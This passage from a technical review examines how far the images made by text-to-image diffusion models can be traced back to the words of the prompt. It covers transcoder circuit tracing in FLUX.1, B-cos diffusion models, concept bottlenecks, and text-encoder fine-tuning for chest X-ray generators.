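| Transcoder error, at "sign" | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) | 1.0 |
| Encoded prompt, directly | (0.4, 0.1) | (2, −1), no gate | 0.7 |

The contributions add up to 4.5. Adding the constant of −1.5 gives a preactivation of 3, so the red feature is active. Without the feature for typically red objects, the preactivation would be −4, and the ReLU would turn the red feature off.

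A second backward pass, starting from the feature for typically red objects, can trace what activated it. This pass might show that 4 of the feature's 5 units came from an earlier feature for the phrase "stop sign" and 1 came directly from the encoded prompt. Repeating this step extends the graph back towards the prompt.

### Growing and pruning the graph

A complete graph would need a backward pass for every active feature at every position that leads to the target. *DifFRACT* limits the number of passes:

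1. Find all the direct contributions to the target, and ignore those smaller than 0.001.
2. Rank the features found so far by their estimated influence on the target.
3. Run a backward pass from each of the top 50, and add their sources to the graph.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the total reaches 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor.
5. Combine the contributions of features that never got their own pass into error nodes, which are separate from the transcoder errors.

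To measure influence through several edges, the researchers drop the signs and divide each contribution by the total that enters the same node. In the invented graph, the sizes add up to 12.9, so the feature for typically red objects has a share of 7/12.9, or 0.54. The "stop sign" feature supplies 0.8 of that feature's input, so the path from "stop sign" to red has a strength of 0.8 × 0.54, or 0.43. With these shares in a matrix $M$, summing over paths of every length gives

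$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\dots=(I-M)^{-1}-I.$$

The researchers then merge all the positions of a feature into one node by adding up its contributions. This can hide a feature that adds 3 at one patch and subtracts 3 at another, though the node keeps a map of where the feature was active. Pruning keeps the most influential features in each stream, up to 80% of the stream's total influence, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. It never removes error nodes.

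A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,400 nodes at first, 900 after merging and 310 after pruning, with about 16,000 edges. The pruned graph is still far too large to read, so the short explanations in the case studies depend on people choosing and grouping the nodes.

The replacement model might also work differently from the original. To check, the researchers removed individual features from the original FLUX.1 [schnell] and compared the resulting changes in other features with the graph's predictions. Over 86 graphs, the rank correlation averaged 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. Ameisen and colleagues report 0.72 for a similar test on a language model. The graphs are decent guides to which effects are large, but features with similar predicted effects could have actual effects that differ tenfold.

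### From text-driven to image-driven computation

For 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature, *DifFRACT* built a graph at each of FLUX.1 [schnell]'s four denoising steps and calculated what share of the total absolute contribution across all edges came from text-stream sources. It repeated the analysis in two slower models, at steps with about the same noise level. The table gives the average share in per cent.

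| Model | Pure noise | About 75% noise | About 50% noise | About 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 89.9 | 28.6 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 77.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 91.5 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 36.1 |

In FLUX.1 [schnell], the proportion of edges that cross between text and image also fell, from 14.9% to 2.0%.

These shares measure contributions within each graph, which starts from the current latent. If the word "cat" produced a cat-shaped region in the first step, that region counts as an image source from then on. The 5% text share at the last step therefore doesn't measure how much of the finished image comes from the prompt. The high text share at the start is unsurprising, because the latent is still pure noise.

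An intervention supports the shift more directly. In 12 prompts with three seeds each, the researchers suppressed the text features for "cat" by multiplying their activations by −30. The cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images when they did this in the first two steps, but from none when they did it in the last two. Multiplying by −30 pushes the model away from cats much harder than removing the features would, so the early result doesn't prove that the picture needed these features. The late result is more convincing for the same reason, since even such a strong push never removed the cat. In another experiment at the same strength, suppressing two features with little influence in the graph left all 85 images unchanged, so a large multiplier does not automatically disrupt a picture.

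The timing agrees with earlier evidence that the prompt fixes the layout in the first steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium relies on text for longer. Half of the contributions in its first graphs come from the encoded prompt without passing through any text feature, so the graphs show little about the route those contributions take.

The text features change with depth. In block 6 of FLUX.1 [schnell], the features that the researchers inspected respond to phrases such as "crochet teddy bear". In block 18, most respond to the end-of-text token or to other positions with little meaning. By then the image stream probably already carries much of the information from the words, although the researchers inspected only 256 of the 49,152 features in each transcoder.

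### Why a white stop sign turns red

FLUX.1 [schnell] tends to draw "a white stop sign" in red. *DifFRACT* traces this to a feature in block 10 of the image stream that is active on red regions of any object. Its graphs contain text features for "red", for related colours such as orange, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes. For this prompt, features for typically red objects are active on the words "stop sign" and strengthen the red feature. Features for "white" weaken it, but not enough to prevent a red sign.

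The researchers tested this on the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. They suppressed features by multiplying their activations by −80. Suppressing the red feature alone fixed the colour in fewer than half of the images. When they also suppressed three of its text sources from the graph, each prompt gave the requested colour in 26 to 30 of the 30 images.

Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one, regardless of which features they are. To check this, a second experiment suppressed the red feature along with three text features chosen in different ways, using eight prompts and 30 seeds. One person labelled the images without knowing which method was used. The figures are percentages.

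| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most active together with the red feature (co-activation) | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
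| From the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

Co-activation requires only a record of which features were active together over 48 prompts, not a graph. The graph set scored higher on colour, 82.1% against 76.7%, but the difference is not statistically significant. It also destroyed fewer objects, 13.8% against 21.7%. This advantage depends on the judge, because a vision-language model that labelled the same images found a gap of only 2.5 percentage points, which was not significant. The graph set had already worked on three of the eight prompts before this comparison.

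Of the roughly 33 objects the graph set destroyed, 30 came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the object in every image. The researchers attribute this to red being part of what makes a strawberry recognisable. If they are right, the association that spoils the requested colour also helps to draw the fruit, so suppressing it to correct the colour damages the fruit as well.

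The graph's advantage is clearer in the other models. Here a vision-language model did all the labelling, and the table includes only prompts and seeds for which it judged the original object to be red.

| Model | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: co-activation | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 79.3 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 81.9 | 62.7 | 7.2 | 31.3 |
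| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 57.6 |

The graph method is better on both measures in all three models, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it still ruins a third of the objects. The comparison supports using the graph to choose which features to edit, but it is weaker evidence that each edge correctly describes the original computation.

### Suppressors, context and words without a region

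Some edges are negative, so a feature can affect an image by suppressing other features. In the graph of a cat feature, *DifFRACT* describes a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative edges. The paper suggests that this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. In 36 images generated from dog prompts, reversing the text feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 images (36.1%).

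The result suggests that the suppressor matters, but the researchers also changed the multiplier for the dog features, from −60 when they suppressed those features alone to −20 in the joint test. Suppressing only the dog features at −20 would have been the proper comparison.

A graph can also identify features that are not active on the word under study. For "a baseball bat on a table", one set of features was active on "baseball bat" and another set, related to words such as "batter" and "glove", was active at other token positions. Suppressing the features on "baseball bat" replaced or removed the object in 45.8% of images. Suppressing the related features usually left something bat-shaped but unrecognisable, such as a plain wooden stick. Three people judged that this happened in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% when the features on "baseball bat" were suppressed. The vision-language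 model's figure for the related features was only 37.5%, because it still classified many of the sticks as bats. If the human judgements are right, much of the information that makes the object a baseball bat reaches the image through other token positions, and tracing only the words "baseball bat" would miss it.

Words that don't correspond to a region of the image can also appear in a graph. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of the red feature contains text features for "left". If the objects switch sides in the prompt, the graph contains features for "right" instead. Multiplying the "right" features by 10 and the "left" features by −10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of 80 images. With multipliers of 30 and −30, most of the images became unrecognisable.

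A negation word can activate a feature in the text stream and still have almost no effect on the image. With prompts such as "a room without a cat", a text feature for emptiness is active on "without", yet the cat was absent from only 8.75% of images. Amplifying the emptiness features raised this to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images, so the word "cat" evidently produces a cat even when it follows "without".

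### What the graphs leave out

The graphs are incomplete even in the region they cover. For image targets, named features account for an average of 46% of the traceable input to the target (its preactivation minus the constant part). Error nodes account for 30%, and the encoded prompt and noisy latent for 12%. Thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text targets, features account for 84%.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what passes between two positions but not why one attends to the other. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Their graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had attended to "B", which doesn't explain how it identified 1945 as correct. Similarly, a graph for the stop sign doesn't explain why the red patches attend as strongly as they do to "sign" and to "white".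 If the colour is wrong because they attend too weakly to "white", the graph won't show the cause.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap for language models by splitting the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. However, the method uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so it loses the linear contributions through feed-forward sublayers that made transcoders attractive.

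The graphs also cannot trace image features back to the typed words, because they begin with T5's output, after the text encoder has mixed information between tokens. A path from the "sign" position may therefore carry information from other words in the prompt. The graphs don't attribute the pooled CLIP vector's influence to any word, because the vector helps set the gates and other values that tracing holds constant.

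The graphs stop after 16 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. They omit all 38 single-stream blocks and three double-stream blocks, including block 18, which two other studies found important for attributes such as gender and facial expression. The interventions run through the whole model, so their effects on the finished picture are real, but how the omitted blocks contribute to those effects is unknown.

A more basic worry is that a transcoder can reproduce a sublayer's outputs while computing them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a small model that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a separate feature for it, although the original model did not treat that input specially. Olah calls the result very preliminary, but it may be relevant to *DifFRACT* because its text transcoders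 are trained mostly on data from padding tokens, which are presumably repetitive. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports another distortion, in which a transcoder that writes to several layers turns a long chain of steps into a sum of short ones. Ameisen and colleagues used that design, but each of *DifFRACT*'s transcoders writes only to its own layer.

The case studies came from an exploratory search. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those in which they found a testable explanation. They chose these graphs before knowing whether the intervention would work, so they could not have picked them for their results. But the success rates apply only to cases where a person had already found something to test, and nobody knows how often that would be possible with a graph for an ordinary prompt.

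## Models built to show each word's contribution

FLUX.1 was not designed to be traced, so circuit tracing has to approximate it. The alternative is a generator whose own calculation splits into one contribution per word. Bernold, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) built one from a type of network originally meant for image classifiers, which they describe in *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks*.

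### Reducing a network to one linear map

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$, sums the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, drop the bias, scale the weights to length 1 (written $\hat w$) and multiply the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{T}x\;\cdot\;|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

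With $B=1$ this is a linear neuron. With a larger $B$, the output is small unless the weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, and it never exceeds the input's length. Take $x=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $B=2$. The weights $(0.6,\,0.8)$ point the same way as $x$ and give the maximum output, 5. The weights $(1,0)$ have a dot product of 3 with $x$ and a cosine of 0.6, so they give $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. Training that rewards large outputs therefore pushes the weights to resemble the inputs they respond to.

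For any one input, the cosine factors are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single one:

$$f(x)=\widetilde W_L\cdots\widetilde W_2\,\widetilde W_1\,x=W(x)\,x.$$

Each input's contribution is its value times its weight in $W(x)$. In the example, the contributions are $0.6\times3=1.8$ and $0.8\times4=3.2$, which add up to exactly 5.

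With biases, the output would be $W(x)\,x+b(x)$, and $b(x)$ can't be attributed to any input. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) left the biases in some small classifiers and found that they made up most of the difference between the scores of the top two classes. Removing the biases makes the sum exact even in a conventional ReLU network, but the weights of such a network generally don't line up with the input, as *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out, so the explanation is harder to read.

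A network without bias terms can also recreate a bias from any part of the input that is always present. Some of the bias-free classifiers learned to use the edges of the image to raise the scores of all classes at once. The explanations correctly highlighted the edges, but this gave a human reader very little information. In a text-to-image model, a token that appears in every prompt could act as a bias in the same way.

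Attention fits this scheme once its weights are known, as it does in circuit tracing, but a B-cos network doesn't need transcoders to replace its other layers.

The sum is exact only for the current input, because $W(x)$ changes with $x$. A word's contribution is therefore not the same as the effect of deleting it, even in a perfect B-cos network. In the example, the second input contributes 3.2. Deleting it leaves $(3,0)$, which gives a dot product of 1.8, a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 1.08, so the output falls by 3.92.

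Classifiers built this way often lose little accuracy. On ImageNet, with a standard training schedule, the B-cos versions of 11 convolutional networks lost between 0.2 and 2.0 percentage points. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points and the largest lost 0.7.

### What had to change in the diffusion model

Bernold and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and replaced the layers of its U-Net with B-cos versions. In cross-attention they put a B-cos layer in place of the value matrix and treated the attention weights as given. A generator also does things that a classifier doesn't, so they had to make further changes:

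- Many samplers add fresh noise between denoising steps, and no word accounts for it. The model uses DDIM, a sampler that can run without added noise.
- CLIP's layers mix information between words, so the model skips them. It uses only the fixed vector with which CLIP represents each token at its input, plus a vector for the token's position.
- Start, end-of-text and padding tokens could absorb contributions that belong to words. The model masks them all.
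- Each pixel has six colour channels, $(r,g,b,1-r,1-g,1-b)$. In the usual three, black is $(0,0,0)$, and a dark red and a bright red can point in the same direction, so a cosine cannot separate them. The six values always add up to 3, which also keeps the outputs away from zero, where alignment would mean little.
- The network predicts the clean image instead of the noise. The output goes back in as part of the next input, so both should use the same encoding, and ordinary noise does not fit one in which each pair of channels adds up to 1.
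- There is no autoencoder. Its decoder would need a B-cos version as well, so the model works directly on pixels, at a resolution of 64×64.

A comparison model shows why some of these changes were necessary. It predicted noise and kept the full CLIP encoder, and its pictures were better. But the end-of-text token contributed more than the words did, and about 70 padding tokens together made up roughly 45% of the total contribution. The image rebuilt from the words' contributions looked like noise. Even after the researchers added the starting noise back, the penguin's orange beak and feet came out bright blue.

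### The relevance score

Let $C_i(h,w,c)$ be the contribution of token $i$ to colour channel $c$ of the pixel at $(h,w)$. The relevance score adds up a token's contributions over the whole picture, drops the sign and divides by the total for all tokens:

$$S_i=\frac{\big|\sum_{h,w,c}C_i(h,w,c)\big|}{\sum_j\big|\sum_{h,w,c}C_j(h,w,c)\big|}.$$

Here is an invented example for the prompt "a green hat", with the contributions already summed over all pixels.

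| Token | To $r,g,b$ | To $1-r,1-g,1-b$ | Sum | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15% |
| green | 25 | −15 | 10 | 25% |
| hat | 14 | 10 | 24 | 60% |

"Green" affects the picture most, but much of its contribution cancels out when the two columns are added. Adding their absolute values instead would give "green" 40 of 70 units, or 57%, and "hat" 34%.

The six channels make this kind of cancellation likely. White is $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and pure green is $(0,1,0,1,0,1)$. A word that only turned white pixels green would contribute the difference, $(-1,0,-1,1,0,1)$. These values add up to zero, so the word's relevance would be 0% however green the picture became.

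Summing first is practical because a single backward pass then gives the scores of all tokens. Keeping every pixel and channel separate would take one pass for each of the 24,576 output values. Summing over one region, such as the hat, would still take only one pass and would link words to a part of the picture. The published scores cover only whole images, and Bernold and colleagues list pixel-level attribution as a next step on their poster.

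### Evidence from penguins, muffins and a missing shark

The training set had 100,000 captioned images, 20,000 each of bananas, cats, goats, flamingos and penguins. Training took about three days on one consumer graphics card.

The main test of completeness is whether the words' contributions add up to the finished picture. For "a penguin with green hat", generated in four steps, the sum was noticeably too dark, because part of the picture came from elsewhere. The researchers therefore rescaled each pair of channels to add up to 1:

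$$R_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{R_{rgb}}{R_{rgb}+R_{1-rgb}}.$$

The mean squared error was then 0.0045, or a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaling assumes that the missing part had the same colours as the part that the words explain. For example, if the words supply 0.3 of red and 0.1 of its complement, rescaling gives a red value of 0.75. But if the missing 0.6 was 0.2 of red and 0.4 of its complement, the true value was 0.5. The assumption evidently held well enough for this penguin, but we can't tell from one picture whether it usually does.

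The next table gives the average relevance of some common tokens over the captions that contain them, in per cent.

| Visible things and colours | Relevance | Little visible meaning | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| muffins | 30.14 | and | 6.24 |
| flamingo | 27.84 | with | 5.79 |
| penguin | 17.06 | & | 4.85 |
| cat | 15.58 | the | 3.85 |
| green | 12.44 | a | 3.01 |
| white | 4.85 | or | 1.87 |

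Nouns tend to score higher, as one would hope. But "white" scores the same as "&", and "cute" gets only 2.34%. Scores are also hard to compare across captions of different lengths, because the scores in each caption must add up to 100%. The average token gets 33% in a three-token caption and 5% in a twenty-token one, so "muffins" may score high partly because recipe titles are short.

Bernold and colleagues also propose using the score to detect failed pictures. When the model left out a shark that the prompt asked for, "shark" had a relevance of 0.18%. The example is encouraging but easy, since sharks were not among the five objects chosen for training. "Stock" averages only 1.26% because it describes a photo's licence, so a low score doesn't always mean that a picture failed. A word can also contribute a lot and still produce the wrong thing, as in one flamingo picture with a purple cloud-like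 shape that the researchers suspect came from "flamingo". To validate a detector, they would have to score many pictures with and without the requested object and count the missed failures and false alarms.

The researchers tested a few prompt edits at a fixed seed. Replacing "flamingo", which had a high relevance score, with "pizza" changed the picture completely, while replacing "small" with "big" changed only some colours. These results fit the scores, but the researchers say the link between relevance and changes in the picture is not immediately clear, because small differences grow during denoising.

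### The noise is still an input

The denoiser also receives the noisy image and the position in the schedule, but the relevance scores don't include either. Bernold and colleagues call these inputs biases and note that positional encodings, which are also biases, had done little harm to explanations in earlier B-cos networks. I don't find this comparison very reassuring, because a positional encoding is the same for every image, whereas the starting noise determines much of the layout.

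The sum leaves out what the noise adds directly to the picture, which is probably one reason why the penguin came out too dark. The noise also influences $W(x)$, through the attention weights and the cosine factors, and the explanation credits this influence to the words. For example, suppose the value of a patch is the word's value, 0.8, times a factor from the noise that is either 0 or 1. With one seed the factor is 0 and the patch is empty. With another it is 1, and the explanation attributes the whole 0.8 to the word, even though the seed determined whether the patch had any content.

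A matrix that depends on the noise can contain the picture's whole layout and still give a good reconstruction. For any picture $y$ and any nonzero prompt $x$, the matrix $yx^{T}/\|x\|^2$ turns the prompt into exactly that picture.

The missing part, at least, is fairly simple to add. In a network without biases, the contributions of all the inputs add up to the output, so the noise and the timestep could have their own rows beside the words, as could the constants that the sampler adds between steps. The words would then be credited with a smaller share of the picture, but the account would not need rescaling.

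### What the design costs in image quality

The model's pictures are small and visibly worse than those of the version that predicts noise. According to the poster, predicting the clean image lowers quality, while leaving out the CLIP encoder slightly improves the FID. The second result is surprising because ordinary U-Nets trained with CLIP depend heavily on context, but this U-Net learned without context from the start, and captions about five objects may not require much of it. FID also doesn't measure whether a color such as green appears on the right object.

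The classifier results suggest that this drawback might shrink in larger models. Converting existing networks into B-cos networks, as Arya, Rao and colleagues do in *B-cosification*, could also make larger models cheaper to build. Their work covers classifiers and networks that learn image representations, but not generators.

### Concept bottlenecks

Other designs build in named concepts instead of word contributions. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, insert a layer in which every known concept, such as "smiling", has one vector for "present" and one for "absent". The network estimates the probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present and passes on a mixture:

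$$w_i=\hat c_i\,w_i^{+}+(1-\hat c_i)\,w_i^{-}.$$

A user can read $\hat c_i$ or overwrite it. Training needs images with labels for every concept and adds a penalty for wrong concept predictions to the usual loss.

No list of concepts covers everything in a picture, so the layer also has a channel for unknown content. When the researchers removed this channel from a generative adversarial network, the FID rose to 44.1. With the channel in place, adding the bottleneck to their diffusion model for faces raised the FID only from 9.1 to 9.3.

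But information can also bypass the labels through the unknown channel. A second penalty pushes this channel's vector to be at right angles to the concept vectors, but it can still carry the same information. If the known vector is $(1,0)$ for a smile and $(-1,0)$ otherwise, and the unknown vector is $(0,1)$ for a smile and $(0,-1)$ otherwise, the two are always at right angles, yet either one is enough to tell whether there is a smile. In the diffusion model, the layer comes after the U-Net's middle block, and a U-Net's skip connections normally let information bypass that point as well.

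Users get some control, but it is weak. Ismail and colleagues took images without a given attribute, switched the attribute on and used a classifier to check whether it had appeared. With 40 face attributes, this worked in 12.6% of cases, compared with 5.1% for a diffusion model with classifier-free guidance.

Later designs change where the bottleneck sits, what must pass through it, or when it is added. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* argues that a layer inside the network suits single-step generators, and places the concepts in the diffusion model's latent space instead. *CoCo-Bot* (2025) sends everything relevant to generation through explicit concepts, which gives a stronger guarantee if the concepts mean what their names suggest. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds the bottleneck to an already trained generator, which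 avoids training one from scratch.

None of this traces a picture to the words of a prompt, because the concepts come from a list and something still has to translate a user's sentence into concept values. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), the model either infers the concepts from the noisy image or takes them directly from the user. The second mode is easier to trace, but the user sets concept values instead of writing a prompt.

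### Prototypes and regions

*Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2026) builds a diffusion model around prototypes, which are visual patterns learned from image patches. The model shows which patterns it uses, where they appear and at which denoising step. It can also expose unwanted correlations in the training data. One of the five test datasets was medical. The patterns can help account for details that no word in the prompt describes, whereas B-cos scores would divide credit for those details among the words. The model does not connect the patterns to a prompt.

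A region-bound prompt gives each phrase its own box and blocks attention between the phrase and image positions outside that box. The phrase therefore cannot act directly on the rest of the picture, but it can still act indirectly because image positions exchange information in every block. The box doesn't correct the phrase's vector, and many of the misreadings that Kaplan and colleagues studied persisted despite the box. The user also has to decide on the layout beforehand.

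### Conditions for exact attribution

Word contributions can add up exactly to a picture only if the words are still separate when the traced calculation begins. This requires either using word vectors without context, as the B-cos model does, or including the text encoder in the linear map. If an ordinary encoder is left outside the map, the scores belong to token positions, and the large shares that go to end-of-text and padding tokens show that these scores may be a poor measure of what each word contributes.

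Every later operation, including the updates between steps and any image decoder, has to be linear once the factors that depend on the input are fixed. Attention meets this condition. So does classifier-free guidance, which is a weighted sum of two predictions, but the prediction without the prompt then needs its own entry. Everything else that contributes to the image without being a word, above all the starting noise, also needs its own entry. The B-cos diffusion model does not yet meet this last requirement.

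Models that use named concepts need a different guarantee, that no information bypasses those concepts through an unlabelled channel. The FID of 44.1 suggests that enforcing this considerably worsens image quality when the list of concepts is incomplete.

Meeting all of these conditions would give an exact account of how the model put one picture together, taking the attention weights and cosine factors as given. It would still take a second run, with the same seed but without the word, to find out whether the hat would have been green anyway.

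## Fine-tuning on chest X-rays with a frozen or trained text encoder

Most developers of medical image generators fine-tune (continue training) an existing model on X-rays and their radiology reports instead of designing one for exact attribution. They must also decide whether to train the text encoder along with the denoiser or keep it frozen. That choice affects which token positions hold the meaning of a word such as "effusion", and so whether anyone can trace the word to a part of the image.

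### RoentGen's recipe

Chambon, Bluethgen and colleagues (2022) built *RoentGen*, an early and influential chest X-ray generator, by training the U-Net and CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 together while keeping the image autoencoder frozen. They used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with reports from a Boston hospital, and selected 38,009 images from a single viewing direction. The prompts were the reports' "impressions", short summaries of the findings. They dropped impressions that were too long for CLIP's 77 tokens and limited the number of healthy cases. Training ran for 60,000 steps of 256 images each.

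Training the text encoder along with the U-Net improved the images, lowering the FID from 85.5 to 54.9. A classifier trained on real X-rays recognised diseases about equally well in both sets of images (0.81 and 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing). In a more detailed test, Chambon and colleagues used a program to write radiology reports from the generated images, then compared those reports with the original prompts. On RadGraph, which measures agreement about findings and how they relate, the trained encoder scored 18.9, the frozen one 13.5, and real X-rays 22.5. None of these tests measured which word produced which finding.

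### Comparing attention with radiologists' boxes

In *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability*, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 162,651 MIMIC-CXR images in two ways, once following RoentGen's recipe and once with the text encoder frozen. They trained the frozen version for 30,000 steps instead of 60,000 because it performed better with the shorter training.

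They tested both versions on phrase grounding, using real X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around eight kinds of finding. For each X-ray, they averaged the attention to the disease name over all cross-attention layers and many denoising steps, much as DAAM does. If the tokenizer had split the name ("cardiomegaly", an enlarged heart, becomes four tokens), they averaged over the pieces. If the sentence didn't name the disease, they used every token in the sentence except the start, end-of-text and padding tokens.

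Three measures compare the resulting map with the box:

- AUC is the probability that a random pixel inside the box receives more attention than a random pixel outside it. Guessing gives 50%.
- Top-1 accuracy is the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies inside the box.
- Contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) is the difference between the average attention inside and outside the box, relative to how much the attention varies.

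With $m$ for the average attention and $s$ for its standard deviation, in the box and in the rest of the image,

$$\text{CNR}=\frac{m_{\text{box}}-m_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{box}}^{2}+s_{\text{rest}}^{2}}}.$$

If the averages are 0.6 inside the box and 0.3 outside, and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.15, the CNR is $0.3/0.25=1.2$. A negative value means that the map's average is lower inside the box than outside. Many papers use the absolute value of the difference, which gives such maps a positive score. In one training run, using the absolute value would have raised the trained encoder's score from 0.075 to 0.386.

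| Model | AUC, % | Top-1, % | CNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 before fine-tuning | 60.6 | 5.7 | 0.321 | 237.6 |
| Fine-tuned, encoder trained | 54 | 10 | 0.133 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuned, encoder frozen | 79 | 45 | 0.920 | 75.5 |

With a trained encoder, the AUC and CNR were lower than those of a model that had never been adapted to X-rays. The frozen encoder had the higher AUC for seven of the eight findings. The exception was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the trained encoder reached 81% and the frozen one 74%, but the trained encoder's results varied a lot between training runs.

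### What the end-of-text token holds

Dombrowski and colleagues then calculated a CNR for each frequent word and special token. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the disease name scored 1.11 with the frozen encoder and −0.23 with the trained one. The end-of-text token scored 0.85 with the frozen encoder and 0.80 with the trained one for atelectasis, and 0.72 and 0.68 across all findings.

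The end-of-text token gave the location about equally well whether the text encoder was frozen or trained. With the frozen encoder, the words gave the location too, which suggests that training weakened it at the words rather than moving it to the end-of-text token.

The researchers suspect that learning the language and the images together is too difficult. I think CLIP's design offers a simpler explanation. Its end-of-text token already summarises the whole prompt. Training optimises noise prediction regardless of which token the information comes from, so a trainable encoder can put everything the U-Net needs into that one token, whereas a frozen encoder's word vectors don't change.

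This could also explain why the trained encoder did worse than guessing on four findings, with an AUC of 40% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). At each image position, the attention weights of all tokens must sum to 1. Suppose the end-of-text token receives 0.6 inside the box and 0.2 outside, and "effusion" always receives a tenth of what is left. The word then gets 0.04 inside and 0.08 outside, so its map is darker where the effusion is.

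The end-of-text token is a poor substitute for the words in tracing because it has only one map for the whole prompt, which can't separate an effusion on the left from an opacity on the right. Some location information may also have moved into the padding. *Padding Tone* found that padding carried content in the jointly trained models it studied, but the X-ray study reports no maps for padding.

Freezing the text encoder after joint training did not help. Dombrowski and colleagues trained the jointly trained model for 10,000 more steps with its encoder frozen, but the AUC was still only 52.1%. The word vectors had already changed before the encoder was frozen.

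Even the frozen encoder's maps do not correspond cleanly to single words. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, "lung" scored 1.41 and "consolidation" 1.34, although a map that followed the meaning of "lung" should cover both lungs. The vector for "lung" may contain information from earlier words, or the U-Net may have learned that "lung" tends to appear in reports about such findings.

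### Does localisation cost image quality?

Dombrowski and colleagues describe a trade-off between image quality and interpretability. The standard FID and a version based on a chest X-ray classifier (7.7 with the trained encoder, 10.1 with the frozen one) both support this, but other results in the same paper don't.

They used a separate classifier to tell apart images generated from prompts about a disease and images generated from healthy reports. Its average AUC was 77.3% with the trained encoder and 77.1% with the frozen one, compared with 84.6% on real X-rays. The frozen encoder scored slightly higher for six of the eight findings. Pneumothorax was again the main exception, at 70.1% with the frozen encoder and 79.6% with the trained one.

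On everyday photographs from COCO, the frozen encoder ended up better on both counts:

| Fine-tuning on COCO | Steps | FID | AUC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.1 | 91.8 |
| Encoder trained | 10,000 | 29.5 | 79.0 |
| Encoder trained | 150,000 | 25.0 | 90.1 |
| Encoder frozen | 10,000 | 25.8 | 91.3 |
| Encoder frozen | 150,000 | 19.4 | 91.5 |

The trained encoder lost much of its localisation at first, then recovered almost all of it over 2.4 million image–text pairs. The X-ray model did not recover in the same way despite processing about 15 million pairs (counting repeats), so its unfamiliar images and vocabulary are a more likely reason than too little training.

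In another experiment, a frozen-encoder model trained on X-rays from a single viewing direction reached an FID of 48.0 and an AUC of 76.9%. That FID is better than the trained encoder's 61.9, but the training data differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the encoder.

The best evidence that freezing the text encoder loses detail is RoentGen's report-writing test, which checks more detail than a disease classifier does. However, Chambon and colleagues also replaced CLIP with SapBERT, a frozen biomedical text encoder, and trained a new U-Net from scratch. This model scored 19.0 on RadGraph, about the same as the trained CLIP encoder's 18.9, although its FID was worse (72.0 against 54.9). The loss of detail may therefore come from how poorly CLIP represents medical language rather than from freezing itself.

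FID values from different papers don't help settle this. RoentGen has an FID of 54.9 in its own paper but 96.1 in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), which introduces its successor, RoentGen-v2. Prompt wording also matters. *JustLLMGRPO* (2026) reports that rewriting the prompts with a language model nearly halved a radiology version of FID without changing the generator's weights.

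### Does a poor map mean that the model lacks understanding?

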